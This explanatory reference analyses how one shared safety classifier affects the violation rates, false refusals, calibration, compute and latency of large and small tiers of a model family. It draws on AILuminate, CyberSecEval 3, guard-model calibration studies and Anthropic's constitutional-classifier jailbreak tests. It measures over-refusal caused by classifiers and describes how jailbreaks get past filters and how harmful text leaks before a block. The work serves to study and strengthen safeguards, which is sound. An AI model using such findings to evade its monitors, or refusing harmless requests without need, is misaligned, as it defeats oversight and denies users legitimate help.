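A classifier's recall also depends partly on the model it protects, so it may catch one tier's violations more easily than another's. The formula then needs a separate recall for each tier. Below, the small tier again starts at 8% and the flagship at 2%.

| Recall on the small tier | Recall on the flagship | Small tier | Flagship | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
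| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.6 points | 4 |
| 0.975 | 0.90 | 0.2% | 0.2% | None | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.5 points | 16 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 6.4% | 0.2% | 6.2 points | 32 |

The tiers end up with equal violation rates only if the classifier's recall is higher on the small tier by exactly enough to offset that tier's higher starting rate. If recall is lower on the small tier, the ratio between the two rates grows. The gap in percentage points widens only if the classifier removes fewer points from the small tier than from the flagship, which would require its recall on the small tier to be less than a quarter of its recall on the flagship. A difference that large seems unlikely between two models from one developer. A developer can therefore fairly safely expect a shared classifier to narrow the gap in percentage points, but can't know how the ratio will change without measuring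 recall on each tier.

### AILuminate: two sizes with one grade

MLCommons released version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). The results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* include five pairs of a larger and a smaller model. In one pair, from Mistral, both models appear with and without output moderation. The models are now old, so their grades are used here only to test the arithmetic.

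| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral Large: Fair | Ministral 8B: Fair |
| Mistral with output moderation | Mistral Large: Good | Ministral 8B: Good |
| Claude 3.5 | Sonnet: Very Good | Haiku: Very Good |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o: Good | GPT-4o mini: Good |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B: Good | 8B: Good |
| Phi 3.5 | MoE: Very Good | Mini: Good |

Moderation clearly raised the level of both Mistral models, but the grades don't show whether it also brought them closer together. The two models differ greatly in size and received the same grade with moderation, but they also shared a grade without it. The Claude, GPT-4o and Llama pairs each shared a grade too, with no added filter.

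The grades are too wide to show whether moderation narrowed the gap between Mistral's two models. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) grades a system "Fair" if its violation rate is 1.5 to 3 times the reference system's, and "Good" if it is 0.5 to 1.5 times. One Fair system can therefore have up to twice the violation rate of another, and one Good system can have almost three times the rate of another. Mistral's models were both Fair without moderation and both Good with it, so the ratio between their violation rates could have risen from below 2 to nearly 3, or the rates could have become identical.

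On one MLCommons results page, the scale for violent crimes has marks at 10.9%, 32.6% and 65.1%. These fit 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times a reference of about 21.7%, so "Good" would run from about 11% to 33% violating answers. If moderation took a large model from 35% to 12% and a small one from 60% to 30%, both would move from Fair to Good. The gap would shrink from 25 points to 18, but the small model's violation rate would rise from 1.7 times the large one's to 2.5 times. It is also hard to infer the filter's recall from the grades, because a move from Fair to Good could reflect any cut in violations from almost nothing to about 83%.

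Measurement error also makes the comparison less certain. AILuminate grades answers with an ensemble of language models that Ghosh and colleagues tuned to miss as few violations as possible, so it labels many acceptable answers as violations. The same bias affects the reference, which is the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and this limits the distortion. But they warn that the error band around a result can span several grades, so even the Phi models, whose grades differ, might not differ much in reality.

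The pairs without an added filter may still have had a classifier. MLCommons reached some systems through the developers' own interfaces, and Ghosh and colleagues note that developers can include additional safeguards there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku could share a grade because their training was similar, because Anthropic applied a filter to both, or because the grade covers a wide range of scores. For Llama 3.1, training is a plausible explanation, since Meta found that smaller Llama 3 models needed a larger proportion of safety examples and adjusted the training mixture for each size.

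A later version of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists bare models separately from complete systems, which would help, but its only Mistral model is Mistral Large, so it can't be used to compare Mistral's tiers. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which measures how well systems resist jailbreaks, withholds the systems' names, so outsiders can't match a small tier to its flagship.

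Employees of Meta and Google helped write AILuminate, which grades those companies' models, and companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included. These conflicts of interest are a reason for some caution about the ranking of companies, but they matter less when comparing two models from one company.

### CyberSecEval 3: the same classifier on two sizes of Llama 3

A more direct test comes from *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests that Meta ran on its Llama 3 models. In one test, the models received requests for help with cyberattacks, sorted by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. When Llama Guard 3 checked both the requests and the answers, the violation rate fell by 50.4% for the 405-billion-parameter model and by 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

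These percentages correspond to r in the formula and are far below 0.9. They were measured on each model's actual violations, so using them doesn't require assuming independence. With the classifier, 49.6% of Llama 3 405B's violations remained, as did 46.1% of Llama 3 70B's. Because these shares are so close, the classifier would have cut any gap between the models roughly in half.

Wan and colleagues show the starting rates only in a chart, and the exact gap depends on them. If the 70B model had started at 15% and the 405B model at 10%, they would have ended at 6.9% and 5.0%, narrowing the gap from 5 points to about 2. If both had started at 10%, the classifier would have created a gap of 0.35 points. Regardless of the starting rates, the classifier raised the ratio of the 405B model's rate to the 70B model's by about 8%. A change that small could easily be noise, so this result fits the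 simple formula well, with a narrower gap and nearly the same ratio.

The classifier had a larger effect in another test in the same paper, which uses prompts that try to make a model attack the system where it runs code. Meta had trained Llama Guard 3 specifically to recognize this kind of abuse, and with the classifier in place the compliance rate fell to zero. Elsewhere, Meta has given rates without the classifier of 10.4% for Llama 3 405B and 3.8% for Llama 3 70B. On those figures, the classifier closed a gap of 6.6 points. However, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* gives a rate of only 1% for the 405B model, so the original gap is uncertain. In Meta's pair of figures, the flagship 405B model was less safe than the 70B model, so it would have needed the classifier more.

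Llama Guard 3 removed about half of the violations for cyberattack requests, where it had to use its general category for non-violent crimes. It removed all of them for code abuse, which had its own category and training data. A developer that wants to equalize its tiers in a particular area should probably train the classifier on that area rather than rely on a broad category. Even with no violations left in the code abuse test, Wan and colleagues expect that real attackers would find prompts that get past both the classifier and the model. Meta made the models, the classifier and the tests, and it had an interest in showing that they work together.

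### What the reduction costs in false refusals

Wan and colleagues also measured false refusals on borderline requests, which are harmless but resemble requests for help with an attack. The rate was negligible without Llama Guard 3. It rose to 2% when the classifier checked only the answers, and to 10% when it checked the requests as well.

With a false positive rate of 10%, the small tier's false refusal rate in the earlier example would rise from 10% to 19% and the flagship's from 3% to 12.7%. The gap between them would shrink by only 0.7 points, while the flagship would refuse four times as many harmless requests. With the output check alone, the rates would be 11.8% and 4.9%. Borderline requests are a small part of normal traffic, so the average customer would see a much smaller increase, but a security professional might see nearly the full increase.

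Meta measured the same trade-off more broadly on Llama 3 405B, using internal tests in eight languages. For four of those languages, the table shows the percentage by which Llama Guard 3 lowered the violation rate and raised the false refusal rate, relative to the model without it. Each cell gives results for the input check alone, the output check alone, and both together, in that order.

| Language | Fall in violation rate (input, output, both) | Rise in false refusal rate (input, output, both) |
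|---|---|---|
| English | 76%, 75%, 86% | 95%, 25%, 102% |
| German | 57%, 60%, 77% | 32%, 14%, 37% |
| Hindi | 54%, 54%, 71% | 60%, 14%, 62% |
| Italian | 34%, 34%, 48% | 27%, 5%, 29% |

In English, the output check removed almost as many violations as the input check and added about a quarter as many false refusals. This makes sense if many borderline requests look suspicious but lead to harmless answers. Adding the input check to the output check raised the reduction in violations from 75% to 86%, but the false refusal rate with both checks was roughly double that of the model alone. For most developers, the output check looks like the better choice. The ranking can change, though, since the input check removed more violations in some of Meta's later tests of Llama Guard 4.

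Suppose a small tier has a violation rate of 8% and a flagship 2%. If the two checks together removed the same share of violations from each tier, the remaining gap would be 0.84 points in English and 3.12 points in Italian. One classifier with one policy would then equalize the tiers much better for customers using English than for those using Italian. The effect also varies by subject. In Meta's English results, the output check removed 82% of hateful answers but only 31% of those about suicide and self-harm, while the input check removed 36% and 62% respectively. Developers can switch Llama Guard's categories on and off individually, so they could enforce only the categories in which the tiers differ most and avoid false refusals from the rest.

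Meta's figures also cast doubt on the assumption of independence. Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of violating English answers when tested alone, but reduced English violations by only 75% as an output check on Llama 3 405B. In the other languages, it caught 80.5% of violating answers overall but reduced the model's violations by between 34% and 60%. The different test sets may explain some of this difference, but it would also be expected if the violations that remain after safety training are harder to recognize than typical ones. Under the formula, a 6-point gap between tiers would shrink to about 0.4 points with a catch rate of 93.1%, but only to 1.5 points with a rate of 75%.

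Meta reported these figures only for the 405B model, so they don't directly show a gap between tiers. The increases in false refusals are especially hard to apply to other model sizes because they depend on how often the model already refuses. If a classifier blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of the model's own refusals, it raises false refusals by about 9% on a tier that already refuses 10% of harmless requests and by about 32% on a tier that refuses 3%. The 102% rise in English could therefore be a modest number of extra refusals from a model that rarely refuses, and the same classifier would produce a much smaller percentage increase on a more cautious tier.

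### How strict to be

A developer can narrow the violation gap further by lowering the classifier's threshold. The invented classifier from the first section of this reference had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% at a threshold of 0.8, and 92% and 5% at a threshold of 0.5. Applied to the two example tiers, it gives these results:

| | Violation rates (small tier, flagship) | Violation gap | False refusal rates (small tier, flagship) |
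|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 8%, 2% | 6 points | 10%, 3% |
| Threshold 0.8 | 1.6%, 0.4% | 1.2 points | 10.9%, 3.97% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.64%, 0.16% | 0.48 points | 14.5%, 7.85% |

Adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.8 removes 4.8 points of the gap between tiers and adds about one point of false refusals to each tier. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 removes another 0.72 points of the gap but adds almost four points of false refusals. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the lower threshold would prevent about 10 violating answers per million requests on the small tier and block about 36,000 more harmless requests. On the flagship, it would prevent only two or three violating answers and block slightly more harmless requests than on the small tier. A strict threshold is therefore easier to justify on the small tier, but if a developer sets different thresholds, the tiers no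 longer fully share a classifier.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) argues that every guardrail faces this kind of trade-off. The paper compares commercial moderation services, small classifiers and general language models prompted to act as moderators. It tests them on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and SAGE, a set of attacks. With a simple instruction, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 0.963 on PHTest and 0.925 on SAGE. When instructed to reason step by step, it scored 0.821 and 0.983, so it caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts. Microsoft's Azure service scored 1.000 on PHTest and 0.010 on SAGE. A shared classifier like that would block almost nothing, so every tier would behave almost exactly as it did before.

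The paper's title overstates its results. Making a classifier stricter blocks more attacks but also more harmless prompts, yet one classifier can still handle both better than another. GPT-4o with a detailed instruction scored higher than Amazon's Bedrock service on all five sets of harmless prompts and three of the five sets of attacks, although it was much slower. Training a better classifier can therefore narrow the violation gap without adding false refusals, which changing the threshold cannot do.

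Everyone who wrote the paper works for Enkrypt AI, whose own moderation service is in the comparison. They describe that service as one of the balanced solutions, and several of them also helped create SAGE. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for the comparison between Gemini's two instructions, since Enkrypt AI doesn't sell either version. However, Kumar and colleagues compared the classifiers' strengths and weaknesses and did not test the same classifier with several model tiers.

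### The missing comparison

Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to put one classifier in front of several sizes of a current model family and report each size's error rates with and without it. The closest recent experiment is *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which placed three guard models in front of InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B. Those two models come from different families and are similar in size, so the experiment can't show how a shared classifier affects differences between tiers.

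Its method would suit a comparison of tiers very well because it separates the guard's blocks from the model's own refusals. A system's total refusals can make a classifier look more useful than it is. In the first section's example, the model alone refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and the classifier flags 80. If their errors are independent, the combined system refuses 98, and the classifier makes 80 of those refusals, or 82%. But the model would have refused 72 of the 80 anyway, so the classifier prevented only 8 violating answers.

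A developer could measure the effect on its own tiers by running the same harmful and harmless prompts through each model with and without the classifier. The harmful prompts would give the classifier's recall on each tier's own violations, and the harmless ones would show how many refusals it adds. The developer would need to repeat each prompt several times, since models don't always make the same decision twice and a gap of half a point between tiers could otherwise be chance. A safety test large enough to compare models without a classifier can be too small to compare them with one, because fewer violations remain. At violation rates of 0.8% and 0.2%, for example, 1,000 harmful prompts would produce only about 8 violating answers from the small tier and 2 from the flagship.

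## Why the same classifier works better on some models than on others

A developer can place a text-reading classifier around any model because it needs only the model's text, but it won't necessarily work equally well on all of them. Models phrase their answers differently, and many guard models learned to recognize violations from the answers of only a few models. The distilled model's numbered list for the landlord looks like many other harmful how-to answers. If another tier gave the same help in the middle of a sympathetic paragraph about difficult tenants, a classifier trained mostly on lists might give it a lower score.

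### Nine guard models and the answers of ten models

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 540 answers from ten openly available chat models. The answers came from HarmBench, a public test set, and many were responses to jailbreak prompts. The researchers calculated each guard model's F1, which combines recall and precision, separately for each chat model's answers.

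| Guard model | Source of the answers it was trained on | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama | 44.4% (Llama 2) | 74.6% (Koala) |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama | 70.0% (OpenChat) | 88.9% (Qwen) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama | 60.0% (Llama 2) | 91.2% (Starling) |
| Aegis Defensive | Mistral | 31.2% (Llama 2) | 89.3% (Zephyr) |
| Aegis Permissive | Mistral | 33.3% (Llama 2) | 83.3% (Starling) |
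| MD-Judge | Not given | 55.6% (Llama 2) | 92.6% (Zephyr) |
| HarmBench-Llama | Several models | 70.6% (Llama 2) | 100% (Qwen) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Several models | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 100% (Qwen) |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 94.5% (Zephyr) |

Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models trained on one model's answers generalize poorly to others, and the table mostly supports this. WildGuard was trained on answers from a varied set of models, and its scores varied by at most 14.5 points across the models tested, while Aegis Defensive's varied by as much as 58.1. Both Aegis models also did best on Zephyr, Starling and OpenChat, which are all derived from Mistral. The comparison probably overstates the performance of the two HarmBench classifiers, though, because the test answers come from the validation set used in developing them.

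Training data can't be the whole explanation. The original Llama Guard was trained on Llama answers and still did worst on Llama 2, as did seven of the other eight guard models. One likely reason is that F1 depends on how often the protected model breaks the policy. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on every model. If 50 of one model's 100 answers are violations, the classifier flags 45 of them and 5 harmless answers, which gives an F1 of 90%. If only 10 of another model's 100 answers are violations, it flags 9 of them and 9 harmless answers, and its F1 falls to 64%. Llama 2 had extensive safety training and may have given few harmful answers to these prompts. Liu and colleagues report how many answers each model contributed but not how many were harmful, so it's unclear how much of the variation in F1 comes from differences in recall.

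Guard models may also misclassify refusals as violations. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and replaced every answer with a single space. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank answers an average probability of 62.9% of being safe when the prompt was harmless, but only 16.4% when the prompt was harmful. It was apparently classifying the request instead of the answer. Such a classifier may flag many harmless refusals from a model that refuses often. These false positives lower F1 but barely affect users, who would have received a refusal anyway.

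Each group also had only 33 to 69 answers, so a few labels could move a score by several points. More importantly for a developer, the ten models belong to different families. Tiers of one family usually have similar post-training and probably phrase their answers more alike, so the classifier's scores should differ less between them. In Wan and colleagues' test of two sizes of Llama 3, Llama Guard 3 removed similar shares of the violations from both. A small tier distilled from another company's model could differ more from the rest of its family.

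### What a score means on each tier

A classifier's score is often treated as a probability, but it only works as one if the classifier is calibrated. Of all the texts that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, 80% really do break the policy. Liu and colleagues measured how far guard models were from this with the expected calibration error. They took the probability that each guard model gave to its own label, "safe" or "unsafe", as its confidence, and sorted the predictions into 15 equal ranges of confidence. In each range, they compared the average confidence with the share of labels that were correct:

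calibration error = sum over all ranges of (share of predictions in the range) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions average 95% confidence but only 80% of them are correct, and the other 40 average 65% confidence but only 60% of them are correct. The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

That would be about as good as the best guard models in the study. Liu and colleagues describe an error above 10% as poor, and the lowest average errors were 11.4% on answers (MD-Judge) and 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard). Several guard models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, were overconfident, with confidence above 90% for most of their labels.

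Calibration error also varied with the model that wrote the answer. For Llama Guard 3, it was 17.1% on Qwen's answers and 36.5% on Koala's. WildGuard had the steadiest F1 of the nine classifiers, but its calibration error was 9.2% on Qwen's answers and 37.3% on Koala's. A similar F1 on two tiers therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier's scores are equally well calibrated on both.

This matters because a shared classifier normally uses one threshold for all tiers. In the hypothetical example below, the classifier scores all of the small tier's answers, harmful and harmless, somewhat lower than the flagship's, perhaps because they are shorter.

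| Threshold | Flagship (recall, false positive rate) | Small tier (recall, false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90%, 1% | 75%, 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 96%, 3% | 90%, 1% |

With a threshold of 0.8 on both tiers, the classifier misses 10% of the flagship's violations and 25% of the small tier's. The written policy is the same for both tiers, but the developer enforces it more leniently on the small tier without having decided to.

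The same score can imply different probabilities of a violation on two tiers, even when the classifier recognizes violations equally well on both. Suppose a score is 20 times as common among violating answers as among acceptable ones. If 8% of the small tier's answers to harmful requests break the policy, a small-tier answer with that score has a 63% chance of being a violation. If the flagship's rate is 2%, the chance is 29%. One score therefore can't be a correct probability for both tiers, and a developer has to choose between equal recall and flags that are equally likely to be right.

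### Newer tests

The chat models in Liu and colleagues' study are now several generations old. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on the output of much newer models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The output came from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and a modified copy of each, whose refusals were suppressed to produce enough violations for the test. The benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and final answer. Three large language models labeled each part by majority vote, and people reviewed the cases where those models couldn't point to supporting text.

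The guard models' average F1 was 75.75% on prompts, 70.53% on final answers and 66.31% on reasoning. Reasoning can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal, and most guard models were trained only on prompts and final answers. If a provider's flagship shows users its reasoning and its small tier answers directly, the flagship's output is harder for the shared classifier to judge.

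Wu and colleagues also split the results by the model family that generated the text. The table shows F1 on final answers for some of the guard models.

| Guard model | Qwen3 answers | Gemma 4 answers |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 62.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 66.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.9% | 63.0% |
| Nemotron Guard 8B | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.1% | 82.0% |
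| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 86.7% | 85.0% |

These differences are much smaller than the ones Liu and colleagues found. Several guard models' scores on the two families differed by no more than two points, so a large gap is avoidable, at least between these two. A guard model doesn't seem to benefit much from being related to the model it protects. ShieldGemma, which is built on Google's Gemma 2, did almost 11 points worse on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, while Qwen3Guard did equally well on both.

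Some of the remaining differences may again come from F1. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flag a lot of safe text, so their precision is lowest when violations are rare. If the Gemma models broke the policy less often than the Qwen models, both guard models would have lower F1 scores on Gemma even with the same recall and false positive rate.

A classifier's accuracy also depends on the subject matter. *Poly-Guard* tested 19 guard models on categories taken from real policies. On the examples based on Instagram's rules, the models' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Individual guard models were just as uneven. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, scored 81.6% on cybersecurity but 13.8% on code generation.

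A classifier that detects some kinds of violations better than others can protect tiers unequally, even if every tier writes in the same style. Suppose it catches 90% of hateful answers and 40% of answers that help users impersonate someone. If four fifths of the flagship's violations are hateful and the rest concern impersonation, the classifier catches 80% of them overall. If the small tier has the opposite mix, the classifier catches 50% of its violations. An input classifier has the same problem, because the tiers may fail to refuse different kinds of requests. A developer should therefore compare tiers within each category before concluding that the classifier has trouble with one tier's style.

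Good results on a public benchmark don't rule any of this out. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, the guard model with the best overall score also had the largest drop in accuracy on new prompts, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

### Does the classifier have to be as capable as the model?

The differences described so far come from style, subject and how often each model breaks the policy. Some researchers think the protected model's capability matters too. *Jailbroken* (2023) argued that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker filter will fail to recognize some of what the model can understand. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) makes the related point that filters have to decide quickly and with little computation, while the model can reason at length.

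If this is right, a fixed classifier protects small tiers better than large ones. A classifier built on a small model is about as capable as the small tier, but it may not be capable enough to evaluate the flagship's most sophisticated answers. This difference could help equalize a family in which the small tier starts with more violations, because higher recall on that tier would reduce both the ratio between the two violation rates and the gap in percentage points, but it would leave the most capable model with the weakest protection.

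The strongest theoretical support comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), who proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, for some models no input filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. The proof doesn't show how many violations a classifier would miss on a commercial model, or whether it would miss more on a flagship than on a small version.

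Ball and colleagues also proved that, in some settings, even an output filter with more computing power than the model can't recognize all of the model's harmful answers, so a larger classifier would not be a complete solution. Both results concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't directly apply to activation probes.

Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, think the security of the whole system depends mainly on the classifier. Sharma and colleagues tested different combinations of safeguards on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break their prototype. Safety training made little difference, with about 16% of the attempts succeeding against a model without it and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

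In a later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rely on that result to compare classifiers that protected different models. The older pair of input and output classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, and testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. The newer exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, and testers found 2 in 226,000. The researchers attribute the improvement to the classifier and argue that the change of model doesn't substantially affect the comparison.

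The evidence for that argument is weaker than it first appears. The 16% and 14% figures compare results with and without safety training. The other side's concern is what happens as the protected model becomes more capable, which that comparison doesn't test. The comparison between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 changed the classifier and the model together, so it can't separate their effects. It also involved few vulnerabilities. At the older system's rate, testers would have expected to find about four in 226,000 queries, and would have found two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time.

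Anthropic has good evidence that a smaller classifier can usefully protect a larger model, contrary to the strongest version of the capability argument. Classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku reduced the success rate of a set of jailbreaks against the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. A later system, whose main classifier was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, protected Opus 4 about as well as the exchange classifier had. However, experts outside the main testing program eventually found attacks on the later system that worked across the whole set of target questions.

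Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones were consistently harder to get past. This fits both the view that the classifier's quality determines the outcome and the view that more capable models need more capable classifiers. Size isn't a reliable measure of a classifier's ability, though. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard's F1 on final answers rose only from 81.5% to 83.6% between its 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. In *Poly-Guard*, the smallest Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version.

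Anthropic's position seems closer to the truth for most of an ordinary usage policy. A classifier can detect instructions for picking a lock even if it couldn't produce them. The capability gap probably matters more when the harm is hard to see. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients. A flagship model could presumably write a subtler plan than a small-tier model could, and a small classifier might miss the problem. To settle the question, a developer would have to run the same classifier on several tiers and measure its recall on each tier's violations, separately for obvious and subtle ones.

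### Making one classifier work more evenly

The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on answers from every tier it will protect. WildGuard's fairly steady F1 suggests that variety in the training data helps, and a developer has easier access to its own tiers than the maker of a public guard model does. But a well-behaved tier produces few violations to learn from. Wu and colleagues addressed this in their benchmark by including copies of the models with suppressed refusals, and a developer could do the same for its training data. The developer should also hold out some answers from each tier to measure recall separately for each. A new tier, especially a distilled one, needs its own test before release.

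A developer can also set a separate threshold for each tier. With the hypothetical classifier above, a threshold of 0.8 on the flagship and 0.6 on the small tier gives both tiers a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. This works because the small tier's harmful and harmless answers both score lower. If only its harmful answers scored lower, a lower threshold would restore recall but block more harmless answers. The developer would then have to choose between equalizing recall and equalizing the false positive rate.

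In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Setting each tier's thresholds this way would block about the same share of traffic on each, but wouldn't guarantee equal recall. WildChat's answers come from ChatGPT, so a developer would need to regenerate them with each of its own tiers for the thresholds to reflect that tier's style.

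Recalibration changes the scores instead of the threshold. In temperature scaling, the developer divides the classifier's logits by a number T, chosen so that the scores best match the actual frequency of violations in a labeled sample. With T = 2, the logits of 2.0 and 0.6 from the Shieldstral example become 1.0 and 0.3, and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The scores still rank the texts in the same order, so for a simple decision to block or release, a new threshold could achieve the same result. Recalibration is more useful when a person or another system uses the score as a probability, for example to decide which answers to review first.

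Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped only a little when they used the same temperature, T, for every answering model. Llama Guard 3's average calibration error across the ten models fell from 27.8% to 25.8%, and the error for individual models still ranged from 15.1% to 33.0%. A different method, which corrects for the label a guard model prefers when given empty text, increased the average error to 39.0%. Temperature scaling worked better when the researchers chose T using 100 labeled examples from the same source as the test data. This suggests that a developer should recalibrate the classifier separately on each tier's answers. However, if a tier's harmful and harmless answers get the same scores, neither recalibration nor a new threshold can separate them, and the developer has to retrain the classifier.

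## What a classifier costs in computing and delay on large and small models

A shared classifier uses roughly the same amount of computing per token for every model tier. Because a small model uses far less computing per token than a large one, the classifier increases the small model's total by a much larger percentage. A classifier can also delay the answer, depending on when it runs. A check that runs after the user has read the answer uses as much computing as one that runs beforehand, but it causes no delay.

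### Computing

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, ignoring some work that grows with the length of the conversation. A guard model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion, while the 8B version of the same model needs 16 billion. If the guard model reads every token once, the added cost is simply a ratio of sizes:

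added computing = parameters of the guard model / parameters of the protected model

The 8B guard model adds 2% to the 405B model, 11% to a 70B model and 100% to the 8B model. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, would add 150% to the smallest of the three. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case only that fraction counts.)

An average over the whole family can hide this. If 80% of a developer's tokens go through the 8B model and 20% through the 405B model, the 8B guard model adds only about 9% to the developer's total computing, but it doubles the computing for the small tier.

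Parameter counts overstate the cost of a classifier when answers are long, because writing a token costs more than reading one. A model can read a whole request in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. API prices reflect this difference, and Sharma and colleagues used them to estimate the cost of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. In their sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, the average input had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. For these exchanges, input and output classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

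The same averages give a rough estimate for a small tier. Suppose the classifiers protected Haiku itself, and writing a token took five times as much computing as reading one. Haiku's own work on the average exchange would then take as much computing as reading 22,358 tokens. The classifiers would read 19,930 tokens, adding about 89% more computing. For a 100-token question with a 1,000-token answer, they would add only 22%. Classifiers therefore add proportionally much more computing to a small tier that summarizes long documents than to one that writes long texts from short instructions.

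Classifiers that reason before they decide use even more computing. Sharma and colleagues also tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to reason about the input and the output. These wrote an average of 233 and 250 tokens of reasoning, together about 80% as many tokens as the protected model's average answer. OpenAI said in its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on efficient chips for language models, reports that OpenAI more recently added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all tool use in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, and described the computing required as significant.

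### Delay

How long a user waits depends on when the check runs. Suppose the flagship starts writing 0.8 seconds after it receives a request and produces 50 tokens per second, while the small tier starts after 0.2 seconds and produces 200 tokens per second. Suppose also that every check takes 0.3 seconds and the answer has 600 tokens.

| What the classifier checks, and when | Wait for the first word (flagship, small tier) | What the user may see before a block |
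|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 s, 0.2 s | No block |
| The request, before the model starts | 1.1 s, 0.5 s | Nothing |
| The request, while the model starts | 0.8 s, 0.3 s | Nothing |
| The answer, in batches of 60 tokens held until checked | 2.3 s, 0.8 s | Earlier batches that passed |
| The answer, in batches of 60 tokens shown at once | 0.8 s, 0.2 s | Earlier batches, plus up to 75 tokens (flagship) or 120 (small tier) |
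| The whole answer, before release | 13.1 s, 3.5 s | Nothing |
| The whole answer, afterwards | 0.8 s, 0.2 s | Everything |

An input check that runs before generation more than doubles the wait on the small tier but adds only 38% on the flagship. Running the check alongside generation removes the delay on the flagship, because the check finishes before the first word is ready. The small tier still has some delay, because its first word is ready before the check finishes. Running both at once also wastes some computation on requests that the system then blocks, but the waste is small as long as blocks are rare.

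Holding back the whole answer adds more delay on the flagship because it writes more slowly. Few people would accept a chatbot that shows nothing for 13 seconds, so developers check answers in batches as the model writes them. Cunningham and colleagues do this with Anthropic's exchange classifier, which scores the request first and then each batch of the answer. The classifier stores its calculations for text it has already read, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

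Smaller batches shorten the wait but require more frequent checks. In the example, one check takes 0.3 seconds, and the small tier writes 60 tokens in that time. With batches of 20 tokens, the checks would fall behind unless the developer ran several at once. If the system shows batches immediately, the faster tier also exposes more text, because the model keeps writing during the check. In 0.3 seconds the flagship adds 15 tokens and the small tier adds 60, so two tiers with the same classifier and threshold can leak different amounts of the same forbidden answer.

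Even a classifier that checks every token without delay may recognize a harmful answer too late. Sharma and colleagues examined this with 10,000 answers from a jailbreak test of their 2025 system, which blocked 96.7% of the attempts. For those only the output classifier had caught, they cut each answer off at the token where the score first passed the threshold and had a language model judge whether the visible part was already harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The system failed to block 330 attempts, so late blocks were a smaller problem than missed ones, but not a negligible one.

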